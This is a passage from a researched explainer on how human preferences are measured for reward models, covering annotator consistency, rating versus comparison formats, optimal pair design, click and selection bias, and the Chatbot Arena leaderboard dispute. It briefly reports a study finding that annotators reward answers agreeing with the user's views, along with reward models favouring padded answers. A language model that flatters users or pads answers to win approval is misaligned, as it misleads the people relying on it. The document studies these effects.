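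The answer also depends on whether people are asked to choose between products or rate them. The most important attributes got 20–30% more weight in choices than in ratings. In the four-laptop example, the buyer's ratings implied that the longer battery life was worth $200. If the same buyer gave price 25% more weight when choosing, the longer battery life would be worth $160. This may be because someone who has to pick one product looks for a single deciding reason, while someone rating products can give credit for every feature.

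### Paying for dinner

Survey respondents don't have to buy what they choose, so they may be careless about price or pick what they would like to be seen choosing. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. Min Ding and two colleagues tested a remedy with diners at a Chinese restaurant in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (2005). Some diners made hypothetical choices between dinner specials, while others ate and paid for a meal determined by one of their choices. Models fitted to the second group's choices were better at predicting decisions that the researchers had not used in the fitting.

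A manufacturer can't build every laptop described in a survey. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) solved this problem with a method that needs only one real version of the product. Researchers use a participant's answers to estimate how much that person would pay for that version, then draw a price at random. If the estimate is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the product at that price. Suppose the product is worth $200 to someone. If their answers imply $260 and the price is $240, they overpay by $40. If their answers imply $150 and the price is $170, they miss a chance to buy it for $30 less than it is worth to them. Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy. In an experiment with iPod packages, the method predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey did.

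Annotators are like the hypothetical diners because they approve recipes they will never cook and programs they will never run. Ding's remedy is hard to apply to them because developers often want annotators to follow a written standard or judge what somebody else would want. A bonus for agreeing with the developer's staff would reward annotators for predicting the staff's judgments, which is useful only if those judgments are right.

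### Asking twice

Conjoint researchers routinely check their surveys in two ways. They leave out a few questions when they fit the part-worths, then test whether the part-worths predict the answers to those questions. They also repeat a question later in the survey to see whether people answer it the same way, which shows how accurate the predictions can be. If a respondent picks the product they usually prefer 80% of the time, two answers to the same question will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and no model can predict more than 80% of the answers.

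*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about its user, found the same result among chatbot users. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, though the sample is small and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. If errors on the two days were independent, no reward model could predict more than 80% of such judgements. People were much less consistent when they had originally called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested reward models only on pairs in which someone had found one answer "much better".

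Few developers can run this check on their own data, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. They usually report agreement between people instead, which would be 50% by chance. Agreement was about 73% among InstructGPT's annotators, and also among researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project. At Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time when they compared chatbot replies.

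These figures mix differences in taste with inconsistency. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time but give the same answer 95% of the time when asked again, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which a personal reward model could learn. If they repeat their own answers only 73% of the time, there may be no personal differences to learn. Hierarchical Bayes and its equivalents for chatbots can estimate how much people differ, but asking the same person the same question again is a more direct test.

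### Ratings or comparisons?

Food researchers had preferred comparisons because tasters used numerical scales so differently. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether the same was true of translations, after unreliable star ratings had apparently spoiled the attempt to train eBay's translation program. The study used 400 German passages from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality, so that raters couldn't just reward the longer one. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

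The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judgements always match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance.

| Agreement | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of each person with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, adjusted for how each one uses the scale | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most consistent people only | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |

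Raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when they compared translations than when they rated them, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between raters was equal in the two formats until the researchers adjusted the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their marks. This corrects for much of the difference in how people use the scale, and raters then agreed more on ratings than on comparisons. A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings also tracked translation quality better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons. Using the ratings-based model to train the translation program raised the program's BLEU score by more than one point. Bilingual students' ratings of 800 translations had therefore improved the program, which 148,000 ratings by eBay shoppers had failed to do.

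In a later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence wrote that comparisons had turned out not to be easier than ratings for translation. That goes further than the evidence. The figures they cite, 0.51 and 0.39 in the last row, come from leaving out half of one group and nearly two-thirds of the other. The raters found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating, where 10 meant very easy.

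A different question is whether the two formats favour the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers and, separately, comparisons between the same answers. They then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison. For 500 pairs judged by people, the results were:

| Result | Share of pairs |
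| --- | --- |
| Same verdict, including ties in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In the paper, ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, but most of that comes from ties, which are common when people can give only whole numbers up to 7. The reversals are more worrying. Both formats produced a winner for about 41% of the pairs, and in a third of those the winners were different. The change of format can't explain all of these reversals, because people also disagreed a lot within one format. One annotator's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie.

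Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot, and people judged the selected answers against those of a reference chatbot. The table shows how much each reward model raised the first chatbot's win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
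| --- | --- | --- |
| By comparing them | +11.2 points | +5.3 points |
| By rating them | +4.3 points | +5.0 points |

A developer who tested with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, but one who tested with ratings would see no advantage. When the researchers asked annotators to explain some of the reversals, their reasons resembled Huber's finding about emphasis. In one case, annotators comparing two answers chose the one with more in it because the other seemed dull, but those rating the chosen answer by itself marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

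### "Hello"

Sometimes people have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two data sets in which the same person had scored very similar items.

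In PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot answers, the same person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 pairs. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions, though this inconsistency matters little because people don't need firm opinions about greetings.

The other data set, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that meant the same thing in different words. People's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Most people were fairly consistent, but a developer who collects only one judgement per item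 can't identify those who weren't.

The researchers argue that this inconsistency does more than add noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so they look both reliable and strict. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people with moderate views as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

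Random utility models already allow for inconsistency. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, the model records a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation when the person is weighing real, conflicting considerations. It works less well when the choice depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the request, because the model then treats an effect of the questionnaire as a fact about the answers.

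### Which answer comes first

Developers can counter order effects by showing the answers in random order. Suppose 80% of people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but in a fifth of comparisons the judge isn't paying attention and picks whichever answer comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 80% + 20% = 84% of the time. If the order is random, it wins 0.8 × 80% + 10% = 74%. Randomising removes the advantage of coming first, but the inattentive judgements still make the preference look weaker than it is.

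*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertisements in chatbot answers, randomises the order and excludes people who fail an attention check. Its developers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and compared the preferences each half implied. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The halves can agree this closely even though individuals are much less consistent. If each judgement favours one option only 60% of the time, two groups of 1,000 judgements will still almost always favour the same one. Splitting the data can't reveal a bias that both halves share, such as a dislike of a particular wording.

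AI judges don't get tired, which also makes them attractive as survey respondents. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used people's Reddit posts to build language-model stand-ins for them, which then answered a conjoint survey about computer monitors. The stand-ins predicted the real users' preferences with 87.7% accuracy. But AI judges can still be swayed by the order in which they see the options. When Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare answers, they ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed. GPT-3.5 had ties in 47% of pairs, compared with 31% for people. Some of these were pairs it had called equal, but the rest were changed verdicts that a developer using only one order would have recorded as preferences.

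### When longer answers are also better

Even perfectly consistent annotators can reveal only the preferences that their choices test. A conjoint survey varies the features of its laptops independently, but chatbot answers are rarely balanced in this way, so their length, format, tone and accuracy tend to vary together.

Suppose in every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other and contains one more useful fact. Annotators pick the longer answer 88% of the time, so its score must be 2 points higher. The developer wants to know how much of that difference comes from the extra words and how much from the extra fact. All the weights below fit the data equally well, but they predict very different results for pairs nobody has judged.

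| Weight of 100 words | Weight of one fact | Chance that 100 words of padding win | Chance that an extra fact wins at equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | 95% | 27% |

A million more comparisons of the same kind would measure the total more precisely but would not show how to divide it. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only those weights that affect the differences between the answers in the data. A penalty on large weights would produce weights of 1 and 1, but only because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. The resulting reward model would give padded answers higher scores, although annotators may not like padding at all.

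In real data, length and number of facts aren't perfectly correlated. If the correlation between the differences in length and in facts is 0.9, the weights can be estimated, but it takes about five times as many comparisons to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes. The developer can also collect pairs in which the longer answer has no extra facts. A few of these would quickly separate the effect of length from the effect of facts.

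Some studies of human feedback have found that people prefer longer text, but the size of the preference varies. Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote longer summaries than people did, and adjusting for length reduced the models' advantage by about five percentage points. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in average length between the answers their annotators preferred and those they rejected. Length may still have affected individual choices, because some annotators could have liked longer answers for their content while others disliked the extra reading. Even when preferred answers are longer on average, annotators may be choosing them for the added content rather than for length itself.

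### Working out the attributes afterwards

Researchers can try to recover the attributes after collecting the comparisons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, authoritative or in line with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices. The regression predicted about 71% of new choices, about as many as a large reward model did. Agreeing with the user's views was among the strongest predictors.

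This regression is close to conjoint analysis, with a part-worth for each feature, except that nobody designed the options. The estimated effect of agreeing with the user controls for the other 22 features, but not for anything missing from the list. If answers that agree with the user also tend to be warmer, and no feature measures warmth, the estimate for agreement will include some of the effect of warmth. The data are still good reason to suspect that annotators reward agreement, since the regression controls for many of the obvious alternative explanations.

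*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, derives features from the differences between answers instead of starting from a list. A language model turns each answer into a long series of numbers that represents its content and style. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few features chosen from a larger set. Another language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices.

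The method identifies which differences occur in the data and, separately, which of them people like. Neither can be determined from a reward model's accuracy. Across seven data sets, a few features that people could understand accounted for most of what opaque reward models could predict. The same feature could have opposite effects in different data sets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in PRISM and in Anthropic's data disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A developer who combined these data sets would be pooling people in different situations as well as people with different tastes.

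### Four versions of the same answer

If a quality never varies within a pair, annotators can't show what they think of it. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in their work on *Community Alignment*, a data set they released in 2025. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models did.

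Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay close to ageing parents, and all four candidate answers recommend putting personal goals first. An annotator who believes that family duties come first can only choose the best-written answer. An annotator with the opposite values may make the same choice, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the two agree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that the usual ways of collecting comparisons could not reveal differences between people even on two of the best-known dimensions of cultural values, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression.

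Raising the randomness of a language model mostly changes its wording, so the researchers instead used prompts that made the candidate answers differ in the values they reflected. If one answer reflected a set of values, similar answers were less likely to appear in the same group. Models trained on choices from these groups were much better at learning people's differing preferences. The published data set contains almost 200,000 comparisons collected this way. The method solves part of the problem by having whoever writes the prompt choose which differences people will judge, a choice conjoint researchers have always had to make.

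This also affects the case for personal reward models. If existing data show little disagreement, people may agree, or the answers they compared may have been too similar to reveal their differences. Adding user-specific weights to a reward model doesn't help if the comparisons don't show how users differ.

### Choosing pairs by design

Statisticians have methods for choosing which measurements to make, known as optimal design. Researchers working on RLHF have begun to apply them to comparisons. The starting point is a formula for how much one comparison reveals about the weights:

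information = p(1 − p) × ΔΔᵀ

Here p is the probability that an annotator picks the first answer, Δ lists the differences between the two answers' features, and ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of products of those differences. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time. Comparisons are therefore most informative when the answers' features differ greatly but people are almost equally likely to choose either answer.

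The information from several comparisons adds up. A D-optimal design picks the comparisons whose total information has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero when some combination of weights can't be estimated, and a larger determinant means a smaller range of weights fits the data. The table applies this to four comparisons of answers that differ by one unit of length, one useful fact or both. It leaves out the factor p(1 − p), treating all pairs as evenly matched.

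| Four comparisons | Total of ΔΔᵀ | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The longer answer always has the extra fact | 4, 4 / 4, 4 | 0 |
| Two pairs differ only in length and two only in facts | 2, 0 / 0, 2 | 4 |
| The longer answer has the extra fact in two pairs and lacks it in two | 4, 0 / 0, 4 | 16 |

The best design is a balanced one of the kind conjoint researchers use. Both attributes change in every pair, so each comparison gives information about both weights, and the balance makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately.

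Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended the method to questions in which people rate or rank several answers. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features and, before anyone answers, compute how often to ask each question. In one of their examples, nearly every question provides the same information, and only one provides evidence about another feature. Random selection from 1,000 questions would pick that question about once in 1,000 draws, whereas the optimal design picks it half the time.

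They also proved that a design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of features. For ten features, the limit is 55 questions, no matter how many the developer could choose from. For the 4,096 features of a common language model, it is about 8.4 million, so the theorem saves little in practice.

A language model can cheaply produce 20 answers to a prompt, which gives 190 possible pairs, but a developer can afford to have people judge only a few. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) presents a method for picking those pairs before annotation begins, which suits companies that send out work in large batches. The method aims to improve the final model trained with direct preference optimization rather than to estimate every weight accurately, so it gives little priority to weights that hardly affect which answers the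 model gives. Viappiani and Boutilier had chosen questions for recommender systems on the same principle.

Han and colleagues proved that the same measure of information determines both how well their method can do and how well any method could do. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's data, their designs consistently needed fewer judgements than common alternatives. They trace the method to the statistics of experimental design, including earlier work on designs for the Bradley–Terry model, and don't mention conjoint analysis in their literature review. The two fields seem to have drawn on the same statistics separately. In 2024, more than 40 years after conjoint surveys became a commercial product, *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* said that few researchers had studied how best to choose the comparisons.

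Others have applied the idea to agents and to the choice of annotators. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent makes a batch of attempts, and the program then selects the most informative pairs, so nobody has to be available to judge after each attempt. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how to select the comparison and the annotator together. If one annotator's choices follow the reward model's scores twice as closely as another's, the first annotator's judgement of an evenly matched pair provides four times as much information. But the calculation treats disagreement with a shared score as unreliability, so someone with firm but unusual tastes could look like a poor annotator and receive fewer questions.

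The formula may also overrate close calls. It favours pairs that people are equally likely to decide either way, and assumes that even a slight preference reflects a real difference in scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often reversed their slight preferences within three days. If those reversals follow the logistic formula, they are ordinary noise and the design already allows for them. If people had no preference and were choosing by position or wording, much of the budget would go to their least meaningful answers. Repeating a small share of the questions would help a developer tell which is happening.

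### Text has no list of attributes

A conjoint researcher can balance a laptop's attributes because engineers chose them and can change them one at a time. A chatbot answer has no fixed set of attributes. They might include accuracy, tone, choice of examples and whether the answer addresses the user's real problem, and the relevant ones change from prompt to prompt. Changing only one is also difficult. A developer could have a language model add 100 words to an answer without adding facts, but the new version may also sound less confident or bury the main point.

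Optimal-design methods don't need a list because they use the numbers with which a language model represents each answer. They can balance those numbers automatically, but that doesn't guarantee balance in the qualities people care about. If the representation barely distinguishes a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, the design can't ensure that annotators see enough such pairs. Liu and colleagues add that many of these methods rely on a simplified local approximation of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good that approximation is when the reward model is a deep network.

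The objection rules out a complete balanced design, but partial ones are still possible. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler matched their translations for length without listing everything else that might affect a rater. A developer can do the same for the few attributes most likely to mislead, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user, and leave the rest to chance. This works only if the pool contains suitable answers. If every candidate gives the same advice, the developer first has to produce answers that give different advice.

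## What happens when the system chooses what people get to judge?

Developers can balance the pairs that annotators judge. Search engines and recommenders rarely get such evidence, because the software picks what people see, and people then pick what to click or rate. Researchers in these fields identified three resulting problems early on. Position bias is people's tendency to click whatever comes first. Selection bias arises when the chance that someone rates an item is related to how much they like it. A feedback loop forms when a system trains on behaviour that its own recommendations caused.

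### Trust in the top result

Learning from clicks requires some idea of what people looked at before they clicked. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often, but clicked the top one far more often.

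The top result may have been better. To test this, the researchers recorded 16 more students and secretly altered the search results for some of them. Five students saw Google's results with the top two swapped, and another five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges compared the results in random order. The table covers searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

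| Order shown | Clicks on the top result when it was the better one | Clicks on the top result when the second was better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 5 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 10 of 17 |

Students noticed quality, but they usually clicked the top result even when the judges thought the second was better. In Google's own order, the better result got 19 of 20 clicks when it was first and 2 of 7 when it was second. These numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant. Clicks also depended on the rest of the list. Students who saw the reversed list clicked results that the judges rated lower on average.

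Joachims's 2002 method, which compares each clicked result with the skipped ones above it, worked better than counting clicks. In the main group, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. But the comparisons always favor a result lower on the screen over one higher up. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) warned that a program trained on them therefore tends to reverse the list.

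### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Their solution was inverse propensity weighting, a method that statisticians already used in surveys and medical research. The propensity is the chance of observing a response, which for a search result is the chance that the user looks at it. The simplest version is

corrected click rate = click rate / propensity

Suppose 10% of users click a result in a position where everyone looks, and 6% click a second result in a position where only half of users look. Among users who looked, the click rates are 10% and 12%, so the second result should rank higher even though it got fewer clicks. To train a ranking, the program weights each click by one divided by the propensity, which is the probability that a user looks at that position. A click in the position that half of users see therefore counts twice.

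The propensities have to be known. Joachims and colleagues estimate them with a small pilot experiment that randomly moves lower results to the top. If the same results get half as many clicks in fifth place as in first, the propensity of fifth place is half that of first. Measuring where people look would not be enough, because the students looked at the top two results about equally and still favoured the first. The pilot measures clicks, so it also captures this trust in the top result, provided that trust raises clicks on every result by the same factor.

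*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) uses weights that rise from 1 for a click on the top result to 2.51 for a click on the tenth. It bases them on the share of clicks at each position, without random swaps. This is riskier than using swaps, since top results get more clicks partly because they are better, and the weights may correct for that difference in quality as if it were a bias.

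The propensities also have to be above zero. If nobody opens the fifth page of results, weighting can't show whether people would have liked what was there. Very small propensities are also a problem, because if only one user in 100 looks at a result, a single accidental click counts as 100.

### Songs people chose to rate

Users of a recommender decide what to rate as well as what to click. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first presented in 2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested whether this matters. They asked users of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. For 5,400 of these users, they compared the answers with ratings the same people had given during normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

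The researchers estimated that listeners had a 22.5% chance of rating a song they would give five stars, but only a 1.4% chance of rating a song they would give one star. A listener who would give one star to 500 songs and five stars to 50 would therefore rate about seven of the songs they dislike and 11 of the songs they love. Their ratings would suggest that they love most of the music they hear, even though they dislike ten times as many songs as they love.

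About 65% of the users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But 78% said they very often rated songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved, and that gap is too small to explain a sixteenfold difference. The radio service probably contributed a lot to the difference, because it used earlier ratings to choose what to play, so people seldom heard songs they would hate.

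Marlin and colleagues then built these chances into a model that predicts ratings. Its average error on the random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. This improvement depended on estimating the chances from 400 other users' ratings of random songs. The error fell much less when the model estimated the chances largely without such ratings.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied propensity weighting to matrix factorisation. They compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases the researcher wants to know what would have happened to people who did not get the film or the drug. Suppose half of a site's users love horror films and hate romances, the other half have the opposite tastes, and people rate almost nothing they hate. A program that predicts five stars for every film will look nearly perfect on the recorded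 ratings. Weighting the few one-star ratings more heavily, to make up for the missing ones, reveals the program's errors.

On the Yahoo song data, weighting reduced the average error of matrix factorisation from 1.15 stars to 0.81. The researchers also built a small online shop with 300 coats and asked 290 people to find the one they would most like to buy. Each person then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error on the random coats only from 0.92 to 0.86. This may be partly because the researchers estimated the coat propensities only from characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, whereas they had used some random ratings to estimate the song propensities.

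In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor propensity estimates gave better results than assuming every rating was equally likely to appear. But *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, still listed how to check propensities for selection bias as an unsolved problem.

### Training on your own recommendations

Recommenders are usually retrained on recent behaviour, some of which they caused. If someone picks a film because it was at the top of the page, the recommender treats the choice as evidence of taste and recommends similar films to that person and to others like them.

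In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied this loop with 100 simulated users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared, and every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list of recommendations. The researchers compared several recommenders, including matrix factorisation, with an ideal one that knew everybody's tastes. They trained each recommender either once after 50 steps or at every step after the first ten.

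The study measured how alike users' choices were by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the share of items chosen by either that were chosen by both. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, they share 5 of 15 items, or 33%. With a single round of training, this overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated training, it kept rising for every recommender except one that ordered items at random, and users did not get correspondingly more value from what they chose. Users who got less value also tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of the user they were paired with.

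The simulation shows that repeated training can produce this pattern without any change in people's tastes. It doesn't show how strong the effect is on a real site, where people also hear about films from friends and critics. Chaney and colleagues advised companies to record what they recommended along with what people chose, because otherwise nobody can later tell how much the recommendations influenced the choices. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the sameness and increased the value users got.

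### Which of these problems reach reward models?

Paid annotation avoids much of this. Schnabel and colleagues point out that when a system assigns the items, its operator knows the propensities and does not have to estimate them. The same is true of a developer who assigns pairs of answers to annotators. Annotators can't choose to judge only the answers they expect to like, and the developer can show the two answers in random order.

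Some selection remains if annotators can skip questions. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs of clips that people could not compare, so their reward models learned less about confusing behaviour. A developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users faces all the problems of a recommender system, because users choose what to ask and whether to rate the reply.

Random assignment also can't supply answers that don't exist yet. Annotators judge answers from particular language models, often earlier versions of the one in training. As reinforcement learning changes that model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. This distribution shift can cause errors even before the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

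Propensity weighting could help in principle. Suppose 1% of the old model's answers that annotators judged contained a table, but the new model uses one in half of its answers. Each judgement of an answer with a table should get a weight of 50. In a set of 1,000 judgements, ten would involve tables, and those ten would count for as much as the other 990 together. If annotators liked six of the ten, the estimated approval rate for answers with tables would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. If the old model never used tables, weighting would not help because there would be no judgements of them to weight.

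A developer has one advantage over a website because language models assign an exact probability to every answer. The correct weight for an answer is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or parts of words. If an answer has 500 of these parts and the new model makes each one 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A few answers with such large weights would dominate the training.

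Collecting new comparisons from the current model is more practical. It stopped Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent from playing endless rallies, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used fresh comparisons to update their models about once a week. This creates a feedback loop like a recommender system's, because people judge text that the model learned to write from earlier judgements.

A recommender can make an item popular by showing it often, then count that popularity as evidence that people like it. In preference learning, an annotator sees both answers in a comparison, so an answer gains no advantage from being common, but the alternatives to it can disappear. If a model writes formal answers 90% of the time and casual ones 10% of the time, 18% of random pairs contain one of each. At 99% and 1%, only 2% do. Including answers from older or different models keeps both styles available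 to compare.

### Chatbot Arena

Public voting sites bring back the biases that paid annotation avoids. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking that AI companies often cite.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and their experience submitting models prompted the study.

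The voters choose to take part, and many seem to be software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

Some models also appear more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often because users like them. Companies can see the prompts sent to their own models, so more appearances give them more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data.

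Part of the dispute over these shares is about which models count as open. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's figure covers only fully open models. It lists another 29.7% separately for models that people can download but whose developers haven't published everything used to make them. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

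Showing some chatbots more often than others can distort their Bradley–Terry scores when a chatbot is better at some prompts than others. It need not do so if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and conditions stay the same. Singh and colleagues simulated four chatbots in which B beat D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. Most early comparisons used the first kind of task, and most later ones used the second. When D was removed halfway through, B's early wins still counted, but B was no longer compared with D on the tasks where D was stronger. B and another chatbot moved up the ranking, and D and the fourth moved down. In the real Arena, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, but the official list of retired models had only 47 names.

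### The best of 27

The most heated argument was about private tests, in which companies could enter several anonymous versions of a model on LMArena, see the scores and release only the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and none from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

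Picking the highest of several scores favours those that are high partly by luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and this random variation is why choosing the higher score gives an advantage. With margins this wide, the higher of two scores for the same model would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points.

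The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

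These estimates measure different things. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding a version that Arena's voters really prefer, which LMArena considers a useful service to developers. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them, although these scores also had wide margins of error. A company that can try 27 versions is more likely to find a version voters prefer than a company that tries only one.

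A model that people prefer in the Arena may not be better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model on 23.5% of a set of Arena prompts, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won on 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the second version scored slightly lower than the first, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had decided the wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in the live ranking. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model also raised the concern that success in the Arena may not carry over to other tasks. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

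Since June 2025, LMArena has publicly listed models retired from voting, under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Under rules published in April 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release, which addresses scores that were high by luck. Companies may still test several versions in private, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three at a time, and for the publication of every score.

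The 2026 rules also state that Arena reweights the votes so that the scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. Search uses the same kind of correction, and Arena is well placed to make it because it sets the probability that each model appears. But Arena doesn't control who visits the site or what they ask, and reweighting can't recover the votes of people who never visit.

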